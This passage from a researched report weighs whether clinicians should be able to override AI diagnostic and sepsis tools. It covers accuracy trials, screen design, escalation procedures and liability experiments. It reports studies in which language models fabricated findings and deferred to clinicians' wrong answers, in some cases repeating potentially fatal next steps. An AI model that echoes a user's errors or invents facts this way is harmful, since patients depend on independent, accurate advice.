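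For language models, the gains so far are small. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) reports an improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation across 15 studies with 498 physicians. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies published by June 2025, but could pool only two on diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians using a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide to show whether the models helped.

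Across the two studies that gave combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, the average gain was 4.9 points. The prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study might fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians working with it did not always do better than the model alone. A hospital can't base a policy on overrides on these averages, because the plausible results range from serious harm to large benefit.

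### How AI compares with doctors on difficult cases

Microsoft researchers have since reported a much larger gap between AI and doctors. Their October 2026 study in Science examined MAI-DxO, a system that works out a diagnosis in steps. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts this with the usual approach, in which a model gets all of a patient's symptoms and results at once.

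*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, describes the test, which uses 304 diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI requests. If they order a test that the published case does not mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Another model grades the diagnosis and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one.

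MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third blocks expensive tests that would add little information. The other two choose tests and check the panel's work.

According to a Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO solved 83% of one set of cases. Generalist physicians solved 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a second set of cases, from American emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

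The 83% score is weak evidence of how the AI would perform on a hospital's wards. A medical journal picked these cases because they were puzzling, and the Korean report credits TechCrunch with the criticism that a hospital would normally send such patients to specialists or discuss them as a team. The gatekeeper also answers every clear question in clinical language, whereas patients forget things and samples get lost. The emergency cases are stronger evidence because they are closer to ordinary work. But no patients were treated based on the answers in either set, and *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. These figures also compare the AI with doctors working separately, so they do not show what would happen if those doctors could override it. Microsoft has arranged a study with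 real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI reasoning model on records of the hospital's emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors across a series of experiments. For the emergency patients, the researchers graded the model's diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. Although the records were real, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the doctors and the model were giving second opinions, not making decisions in real time or managing patients.

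A language model can also reach the correct final diagnosis after weaker reasoning earlier in the case. Mass General Brigham researchers gave 21 language models 29 standard cases in stages. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. A ward doctor needs that list when a patient arrives, before test results make the answer obvious.

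### What cardiologists caught

In a trial with real patients' records, cardiologists did better with AI and caught some of the information it made up. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE on 107 patients with suspected inherited heart muscle disease. Nine general cardiologists did the assessments, one with AMIE and one without it for each patient. Subspecialists who didn't know which assessments had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

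The cardiologists documented AMIE's fabrications and misreadings in eight cases. In one, AMIE described an abnormality of the left ventricle that appeared in none of the imaging reports. When the cardiologist asked about it directly, AMIE withdrew the claim. O'Sullivan and colleagues say that direct questioning could often correct such errors.

The eight cases include only fabrications that cardiologists noticed, so they don't show that specialists catch most fabrications. To measure the share caught, someone would have to check all of AMIE's statements against the records. The trial does show that doctors can benefit from a tool that sometimes makes things up, provided they have the original reports and time to question it.

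### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use AI every day may become worse at working without it. The evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a randomized trial of 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In a 2025 study of colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before they began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterward.

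If AI caused that fall, doctors working without it missed adenomas in about 6 more patients per 100. But the study compared two periods with no control group, so changes in patients or workload could explain some or all of the difference. One study of this kind gives hospitals a reason to measure from time to time how well doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't prove that AI erodes their skill.

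Skill loss would weaken clinicians' authority, and no policy could fix that. A hospital might keep doctors in charge so that they can catch the tool's errors, but using the tool every day could make them less able to see those errors. Doctors would also have to work without it whenever the software failed, as the rib fracture tool once did. But if a tool finds many more adenomas and almost never goes offline, patients may be better off with it even if doctors become less skilled at working without it.

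### The case for a clinician's final say

Clinicians often have information about the patient that the tool lacks. In the cardiology trial, AMIE had no access to test dates, and it inferred from two different measurements of how well a patient's heart was pumping that one must be wrong. A cardiologist read the chart and found that the patient had been treated between the two tests, so both were right. Similarly, Adam Hart could see his patient's dialysis catheter.

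Most experiments with prewritten cases give the doctor and the model the same text, which removes the doctor's advantage of having information the model lacks. They therefore underestimate what a clinician can add at the bedside. This advantage may shrink as tools get access to more of the record, and sometimes the model already has information the clinician lacks, such as an old wound infection that the nurse has never heard about.

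Responsibility is a common argument for giving clinicians the final say, but it shows only that power and responsibility should go together. Patients and courts can identify the licensed clinician who made a decision, whereas responsibility for an AI tool is spread across its developer, the hospital and its users. It would be unfair to hold a nurse responsible for following a recommendation she had no power to reject, but a hospital could avoid this by accepting the responsibility itself when it limits her power to override.

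Patient consent is a stronger reason to give clinicians the final say. A patient may refuse an operation that the tool recommends, or accept a higher risk of dying in order to stay at home, so somebody has to be able to depart from the recommendation, however accurate the tool is. Tests of diagnostic accuracy don't measure these preferences, and *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests, as a hypothesis, that clinicians can draw them out in ways that software cannot. But consent protects the patient's choice, so it doesn't justify a doctor overriding a correct diagnosis because she prefers her own.

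The remaining argument is that clinicians and models make different mistakes, so each can catch the other's. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2025 Lancet Digital Health study in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. The dermatology counts partly support this argument. The AI was wrong in 92 decisions. The physician's initial answer was right in 48 of these and wrong in the other 44. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions. The actual number was 1.6 times as high, above the limit of 1.2 in the paired-error audit proposed by Amoei and colleagues. Physicians could have caught about half of the AI's errors, and they kept the right answer in 31 of those 48 decisions.

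### The case for limiting it

Letting clinicians override an AI tool improves accuracy only if they are right more often than the tool when the two disagree. In the dermatology study, among decisions where only the physician or only the AI was right at first, physicians declined the AI's answer 92 times. They were right to do so 31 times and wrong 61 times. Overall accuracy would have been higher if they had not been able to reject the AI's answer.

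The balance is quite different for other tools:

| Setting | Disagreements | Tool right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions, where only one was right at first | 219 | 171 (78%) | 48 (22%) |
| Trauma X-rays, radiologists who could consult the tool | 144 | 76 (53%) | 68 (47%) |
| Hypothetical hospital's sepsis alert, if a nurse doubted every one | 135 | 40 (30%) | 95 (70%) |

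The dermatology row gives some support to restricting overrides. The X-ray row gives almost none, since the radiologists were right nearly half the time, and the sepsis row gives none. Nurses still shouldn't ignore the sepsis alert, because missing sepsis is usually worse than doing an unnecessary blood test. But "the computer is more accurate" is a poor reason for requiring Melissa Beebe to get permission.

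The evidence for reducing human work is better in narrow tasks where researchers have followed patients over time. In Sweden, a trial randomized about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, but it tested a whole way of working on ordinary patients, which written cases cannot do. It supports reducing human reading of screening mammograms but provides very little evidence about sepsis or emergency diagnosis.

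### Whether accuracy on set cases settles the matter

Accuracy on test cases doesn't settle who should decide, partly because a tool can be less accurate at the hospital that uses it. The dermatology results let us estimate what would happen if the AI were wrong more often. The first row below shows the actual results. The other two assume that physicians saw more of the questions the AI got wrong and fewer of those it got right, but responded to its advice in the same way.

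| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Physicians alone | Physicians free to reject the AI | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| 25% | 68% | 76% | 75% |
| 50% | 63% | 62% | 50% |

Following the AI every time gives the best results until about 24% of its answers are wrong. Beyond that, physicians do better if they can reject its advice. When half its answers are wrong, they would do about as well without it. This is a rough calculation, and physicians who noticed so many errors would probably start trusting the AI less. But it shows why a hospital might accept some bad overrides to protect against a malfunctioning tool. A faulty update can affect every patient the tool assesses, rather than the one patient usually affected by a doctor's mistake.

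A hospital can use local testing to find out which row it is in, at least for common conditions. For small groups, such as patients with both leukemia and sepsis, the estimates are too uncertain to show this. Limits on overrides are hard to justify for patients like these, even if the tool does very well on average.

Counting errors also treats them as equally bad. Hart refused to give a treatment that he thought would harm his patient. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert and skips the blood test also rejects a recommendation, but she may let a treatable infection get worse. A hospital could let clinicians refuse any action they believe will cause immediate harm, but require a quick second opinion, available at any hour, before anyone skips a low-risk test.

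Banning overrides outright would require much better evidence than any of these studies provides. The evidence would have to show that the tool outperforms the hospital's clinicians when they disagree about the hospital's own patients, and that patients do better as a result. Even then, patients could still refuse what the tool recommends. Where a tool is clearly more accurate but has not met that standard, a hospital can ask a second clinician to review the disagreement. For example, a radiologist who wants to dismiss a finding the software flagged could show the scan to a colleague. Ideally, the colleague would read the scan before seeing either opinion, since she is as open to automation bias as the first radiologist.

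## Designing the point of decision so that clinicians can disagree

A second radiologist who reads a scan without knowing anyone's opinion is a good but expensive check on AI advice. Hospitals can get some of the same independence for less money through the design of the screen. The screen can prompt clinicians for their own view before showing the advice, and its design affects how easy it is to disagree. Researchers have compared several designs in randomized trials, but used case descriptions rather than the participants' own patients.

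### Who answers first

Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgment in every case before seeing the model's. A physician who has already written "heart failure" can compare it with the model's "pneumonia," and the record will show whether she changed her mind. Kempt and Nagel (2021) warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* that a physician who sees the machine's diagnosis first could work backward to a matching one of her own.

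A trial comparing the two orders nevertheless slightly favored showing the model's diagnoses first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 physicians saw the model's diagnoses before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the model, and then revised their answers. The model also compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticized both.

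Physicians scored 85% when the model answered first and 82% when they answered before seeing its output. The second group scored 75% on its initial answers, written without AI. The 3-point gap could easily be due to chance, but on final diagnoses and next steps alone, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the model answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

This result doesn't settle which order a hospital should use. The model alone scored about 90%, so physicians who relied on it heavily would do well, and the trial planted no errors to test for overreliance. The model's second opinions were also less independent than they should have been. It was instructed to analyze each case before considering the physician's answers, but in a sample of cases it repeated all of the physician's next steps 52% of the time when it answered second, compared with 24% when it answered first.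 The gap was even wider for diagnoses. The trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), also reports that the model left out the comparison in 10% of the cases where it answered second.

A model that copies a clinician can also copy her mistakes. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published cases. When the prompt included an expert's list of possible diagnoses, the models named the correct one 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it from the list. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, they named it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o named it 29.8 points less often. The misleading prompts also contained bad next steps, some of which physicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o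 repeated 78% of those, and the best configuration of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues found two partial remedies. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in the three models they tested. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs cut the share of potentially fatal steps it repeated from 32% to 5%.

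A hospital can avoid most of the problem by having the model answer before the clinician enters an opinion, then hiding the answer until she has entered one. She should still be able to give the model facts, such as a catheter she has noticed, without telling it her diagnosis. Neither of Everett's groups used this design, so the trial doesn't show how well it performs.

Recording a view first has drawbacks. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) describes clinicians who underuse AI second opinions because they anchor on their own first impression. Recording a view also takes time, though probably not much. Physicians in the trial spent 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first, a difference that was not statistically significant. At an extra minute per alert, the hypothetical hospital's 135 monthly sepsis alerts would add a little over two hours of work a month, spread across the whole nursing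 staff.

### What the screen shows

Once the advice appears, clinicians need a way to tell how far to trust it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six written cases with or without accuracy cues. As in their earlier trial, they planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

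The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences describes the two cues. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. Below it, a traffic light showed the average confidence of three language models in that specific recommendation. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that accuracy but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

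The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. Half of the cases came with bad advice, so the warnings had far more chances to help than they would with a good tool. The traffic light also depends on three models detecting the error, one of which was GPT-5.1 itself. These models may be better at detecting errors planted by researchers than errors that language models tend to make on their own.

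Explanations are another common aid. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose the same 20 cases from a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's advice in different formats:

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's top answer correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
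|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists find errors in GPT-4's advice. Their figures support this when reasoning is compared with a list of five diagnoses, which may look so complete that radiologists stop considering others. But radiologists who saw little or no explanation avoided GPT-4's wrong answers about as well as those who saw its full reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning also accepted correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the explanation contained errors and 91% when it was sound, so they may not have been checking it closely.

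Part of the 12-point gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after statistical adjustment for accuracy. It had no significant advantage in cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, although that comparison left out the cases where the format could have mattered most.

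An explanation helps a clinician check advice when it points to something she can verify. If an alert cites "Lactate 3.1 at 01:40", she can look up the lab result, and she may know that the sample was old. An explanation that cites only an overall pattern suggesting sepsis gives her nothing to look up, yet it can make the alert sound better founded. A fluent explanation from a language model may not describe how the model reached its answer. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) cites evidence that explanations can create a false sense of justification. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues), a review of guidance on decision support, describes the evidence on whether explanations are useful to clinicians as inconclusive.

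Checking also takes time. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), senior clinicians spent extra time comparing a tool's logic with their own, while junior ones used it to structure their analysis. A short list of facts therefore suits a ward better than a page of reasoning. For a sepsis alert, the list should include the readings that raised the score, when staff took them, and any important facts the model did not use. With such a list, Melissa Beebe could have seen whether the model had accounted for her patient's leukemia.

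### Letting the tool abstain

A tool could also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. In a study of 259 hospital clinicians in nine states, this left clinicians worse off than if they had no AI, although in theory it should not.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, used real cases of acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. For each disease, the AI gave a score from 0 to 100. Half the clinicians saw every score. For the others, the screen replaced incorrect scores with the message "the model defers to you." These are the results for the diseases where the AI was wrong or would have abstained:

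| | No AI | All scores shown | Unreliable scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad advice stopped the overtreatment that the advice had caused, but not the undertreatment. For every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians left out about 11 more when the tool abstained than when they had no AI. They may have taken an abstention as a "no," even though all of them had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that clinicians thought more readily of the diseases whose scores were visible.

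A real tool would probably do worse, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. But the 78 clinicians who had used decision support at work regained all of their lost accuracy when the tool abstained. This suggests that practice might help, although these clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, which could explain the result instead.

Hospitals can't avoid this problem entirely, because some tools have to give no result at times. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, should show no score until a blood count is back. A blank space on the screen could reassure a nurse who should be worried. A message such as "No sepsis score yet: blood count missing. Assess this patient as usual" would be safer, though a hospital should test the wording with its own nurses.

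The radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar proposes showing AI assistance only when the clinician is unsure, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, AI assistance did not improve average accuracy, and uncertain AI advice made performance worse. His proposal would interrupt confident radiologists less often, but it would also hide the advice from those who were confident and wrong.

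### How hard it is to say no

In *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she overrides the tool, she has to document and justify the decision and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. Following the tool could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but she would have much less to explain.

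A sepsis alert usually has the opposite imbalance, because dismissing it takes a click while following it means drawing blood. A hospital should therefore compare all the work each choice creates, rather than the number of clicks. Time pressure can also make clinicians more likely either to accept a recommendation or to reject it. *SimClinician* (2025) cites research in which overloaded physicians were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice, to preserve their autonomy.

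Many proposals would have clinicians write down a reason whenever they override a recommendation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A nursing perspective on human-AI collaboration in personalized breast cancer care pathways*, want the record to include the AI's output, the clinician's reasons, the patient's preferences and the final action. The next shift could then see why a nurse declined a protocol, and the nurse would have evidence if someone later questioned the decision. Having to give a reason might also make the nurse reconsider before dismissing the third alert of the night. The hospital could use the reasons to find faults in the tool.

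A hospital that requires reasons only for overrides is wrongly treating agreement as safe. In the hypothetical hospital, 95 of the 135 alerts are false, so a nurse who follows one has as much to explain as a nurse who doesn't. Kempt and Nagel's case for second opinions rests partly on the idea that a physician has more to justify when she and the machine disagree, as Jongsma and Sand explain in a reply. That idea makes sense for a tool that is nearly always right. Pozzi and colleagues criticize the assumption that agreement between clinician and AI is unproblematic. If both are wrong and the patient is harmed, the hospital will have no record of why the clinician agreed.

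It would also take nurses more than three hours a month to justify 95 correct overrides in writing, at two minutes each, and many would probably just write "clinical judgment." It would be better for the hospital to ask for a one-tap reason whether the nurse accepts or declines, which would take 11 minutes a month at five seconds per alert. The hospital could reserve written reasons for choices that might cause serious harm, including decisions to follow the tool.

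Reporting a bad recommendation should be just as quick. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, describes a pilot project to let radiologists reject AI findings inside their imaging software. Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist, said at the same session that busy colleagues won't search through documentation for a vendor's email address to report a single case. Some in the audience worried that a hospital could use a recorded disagreement against them, a problem that software design can't fix.

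### What to do about a disagreement

Kempt and Nagel propose that another physician give a second opinion whenever an AI diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. Amoei and colleagues would also send disagreements to an independent second clinician, because always siding with one party would undo the benefit of two separate judgments.

Sending every disagreement to a second clinician would take a lot of work. Radiologists and the fracture tool in the trauma study disagreed in one case in eight, and nurses at the hypothetical hospital might reasonably doubt several sepsis alerts a day. A second opinion can also come too late. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI tool recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient. Waiting for a colleague could delay treatment that works only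 if it starts promptly, and the colleague might suggest a third option. The doctor might do better to reconsider her plan in light of the tool's advice, and perhaps choose a short course of blood thinners.

These objections are good reasons to limit second opinions to disagreements where a mistake could do serious harm. Zhang and colleagues would require escalation for high-risk disagreements, and also when the tool reports low confidence or is operating outside the uses for which it has been validated. A hospital could adopt this procedure:

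| Disagreement | Who decides | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Neither choice is likely to do serious harm | The treating clinician | Care continues without a review |
| One choice could do serious harm, but there is time to ask | The treating clinician, after an independent second clinician assesses the patient | Staff do safe tests and watch the patient closely |
| The patient needs treatment now | The most senior clinician at the bedside | Treatment starts, and the second clinician reviews it afterward |

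The second clinician offers an opinion rather than permission, so a nurse can still refuse to give a treatment she believes will cause immediate harm. If the two clinicians disagree, the physician responsible for the patient should decide, considering the patient's wishes. The case for this procedure rests on argument, so a hospital that adopts it should check how long reviews take at night.

### One alert from start to finish

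Suppose the hypothetical hospital's sepsis model flags a man in bed 14 at 2:10 a.m. He is on dialysis and had hip surgery the day before. The model has already stored its score, but the nurse's screen first asks whether he might have a serious infection. After she answers, it shows this:

- **Sepsis alert, 2:10 a.m.** About 3 in 10 alerts are correct. The hospital has no separate figure for dialysis patients.
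- **What raised the score:** heart rate up from 84 to 112 since 10 p.m.; temperature 38.3°C at 1:50 a.m.; high white cell count at 6 p.m.
- **What the model did not use:** dialysis, yesterday's surgery.
- **Blood tests:** accept or decline.
- **Intravenous fluids:** accept or decline.

The nurse can see that the blood count is eight hours old and that surgery might explain some of the changes. Because the screen lists the tests and the fluids separately, she can accept part of the protocol and reject the rest. The times below are illustrative.

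| Time | Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | The nurse looks at the patient and taps "unsure." | 2 minutes, after which the alert opens anyway |
| 2:12 | She accepts the blood tests with the reason "possible infection" and declines the fluids with the reason "could harm this patient." | 3 minutes |
| 2:15 | The system pages the physician on call, because withholding fluids from a patient with sepsis could be dangerous. The nurse draws blood and rechecks his blood pressure, which is stable. | 10 minutes for the physician to arrive, after which the page goes to the intensive care physician |
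| 2:24 | The physician examines him and enters a plan before opening the alert or the nurse's answers. She orders antibiotics and no fluids for now. | 10 minutes |
| 2:34 | The screen shows the alert, the nurse's choices and the physician's plan together. The physician confirms the plan, writes one sentence about the fluids and signs. | 2 minutes |

The physician will probably guess that an alert prompted the page, so her opinion is not fully independent. But she learns which part of the protocol the nurse declined only after she has made her own plan.

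The record now contains the score and software version, the nurse's first impression, both of her choices with reasons, and the physician's plan before and after she saw the alert. The nurse has tapped five times without typing anything. If the patient's blood pressure had fallen sharply at 2:15, the nurse would have called the emergency team immediately and completed the rest of the screen later.

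## Protecting clinicians who override or report a tool

The hypothetical hospital's record of the patient in bed 14 could help the nurse who declined the fluids, because it shows that she looked at him, gave a reason and had a physician at his bedside within minutes. But a manager or a lawyer could also use it against her, as evidence that she rejected part of a sepsis protocol. If she expects that, she may accept the fluids next time, even though the hospital's policy lets her decline them.

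### Why a right to override goes unused

Discipline is the most obvious threat to clinicians who override or report a tool, and Melissa Beebe feared it. Rank can also deter them. Adam Hart stood up to his charge nurse, but a nurse in her first month might not have.

Some doctors worry that they could be sued for overriding an AI tool. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read head CTs remotely with a tool that looks for bleeding. Of these, 32% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool, and 31% said its frequent false alerts made them second-guess themselves. Yet only two of the 65 trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression. Their fear may therefore lead to extra consultations more often than to changed diagnoses, though a survey can't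 show what they did.

Some of these radiologists complained that the tool's output arrived late, and some worried about findings that appeared after they had signed their reports. "It could potentially 'frame' me," one wrote. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. A hospital that does this should also record when each finding reached the radiologist's screen.

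Productivity targets can also discourage clinicians from overriding a tool, though less visibly. Suppose a radiologist reads 64 scans in a shift and disagrees with the tool on one in eight, the rate in the trauma X-ray study. At five minutes each, those eight disagreements take 40 minutes. If her target allows no time for them, the easiest way to meet it is to agree with the tool. Managers may raise the target because they expect AI to save time, but only 7 of the 65 radiologists said it had shortened their readings.

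Monitoring adds to the pressure. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports that 65% of hospital nursing professionals surveyed in September 2026 reported behavioral tracking. That figure doesn't show whether managers use the data against anyone, but nurses who know that software records their response to every alert have a reason to accept its recommendations.

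These fears can fade. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes interviews with British radiologists before and after their hospital began using a tool that prioritizes chest X-rays. Beforehand, their main legal and ethical concern was liability. Some were slightly wary of disagreeing with the tool at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they could see the patient's history and earlier images, which were not available to the tool. They were also senior staff in the National Health Service, which generally covers negligence claims against its hospital doctors, so they had more reason to feel secure than a new nurse in an American hospital would.

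### What nurses, hospitals and vendors report

Wells and Park held focus groups with nurses for their November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They conclude that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools and give them no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error. They cite Scientific American's reporting and a 2024 survey by National Nurses United for this conclusion, so the evidence is only partly new.

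National Nurses United surveyed 2,300 of its members and found that 60% did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when adopting AI, according to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. About half worked in facilities that used algorithms to rate how sick patients were, and about two-thirds said the ratings did not match their own assessments, according to the union's *Risky Business*. Twenty-nine percent said they could not override the system when they disagreed. Where software predicted patients' outcomes and risks, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgment (Advisory Board, 2024).

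Tech Policy Press describes National Nurses United, which sponsored the survey, as far more adversarial toward AI than most American unions, and its members may share that attitude. The survey is also more than two years old. It is reasonable evidence that many nurses believed they had no way to disagree, but weak evidence of how common the problem is now.

Hospitals have said less publicly. Mission Hospital in North Carolina, whose nurses had criticized AI, did not respond to Healthcare Brew, and the American Hospital Association declined to comment. UC Davis and Kaiser maintain that decisions belong to their staff. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings found its sepsis model improved outcomes and that the second version performs better. The second version is more accurate than the first, but that doesn't help a nurse who expects to be punished for doubting an alert.

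Clinicians' fear of being disciplined for overrides is much better documented than actual discipline, and none of these accounts gives the number of clinicians hospitals have disciplined.

### Liability for following or rejecting advice

To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the clinician owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. A breach means falling short of what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same circumstances. AI advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow or reject it, which gives four situations:

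| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice was right** | Low risk. The advice probably caused no injury, and the tool's record supports the clinician. | High risk if the patient comes to harm. The record shows a correct warning that she dismissed. |
| **Advice was wrong** | She may be negligent if a careful colleague would have noticed the error. The developer and hospital may share the blame. | Low risk, unless her own plan injured the patient. |

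Rejecting correct advice is not automatically negligent, because the legal test is what was reasonable at the time. But a nurse who correctly rejects one of the hypothetical hospital's 95 false sepsis alerts gets no legal benefit, since no one would sue her for skipping an unnecessary blood test, while rejecting one of the 40 correct alerts might land her in court. A nurse who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would therefore order the tests after every alert.

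Courts have decided very little about clinicians who override or report an AI tool. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) call formal precedent scarce in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from an American surgeons' society. In the closest cases, which involve older tools, courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, and judges have noted that physicians must verify critical information themselves. These rulings don't establish how a court would treat a clinician who rejects good advice.

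### How mock jurors judge disagreement

With so few cases, researchers have turned to experiments. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When the case did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 50% when an AI tool had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the tool had found it.

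When both the radiologist and the tool had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the tool's negative results were wrong cut the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says people who learn that AI is imperfect also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. The hospital's own finding that 7 in 10 alerts are false could therefore be useful evidence for a nurse who dismissed a correct sepsis alert.

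In a later experiment by the same group, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that AI had flagged. If he had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care. If he had read it before the flag and again afterward, 53% did. The study can't separate the effect of forming an independent opinion from that of looking twice. Either way, the result gives clinicians a legal reason, as well as medical ones, to record their own view before seeing the AI's.

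Treatment decisions produce a smaller penalty. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a physician whose treatment decision harmed a patient after the physician received advice from an AI system. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American adults and extended it to Germans, including 248 physicians, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

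Grouping the results by the dose that the patient received isolates the effect of disagreeing with the AI:

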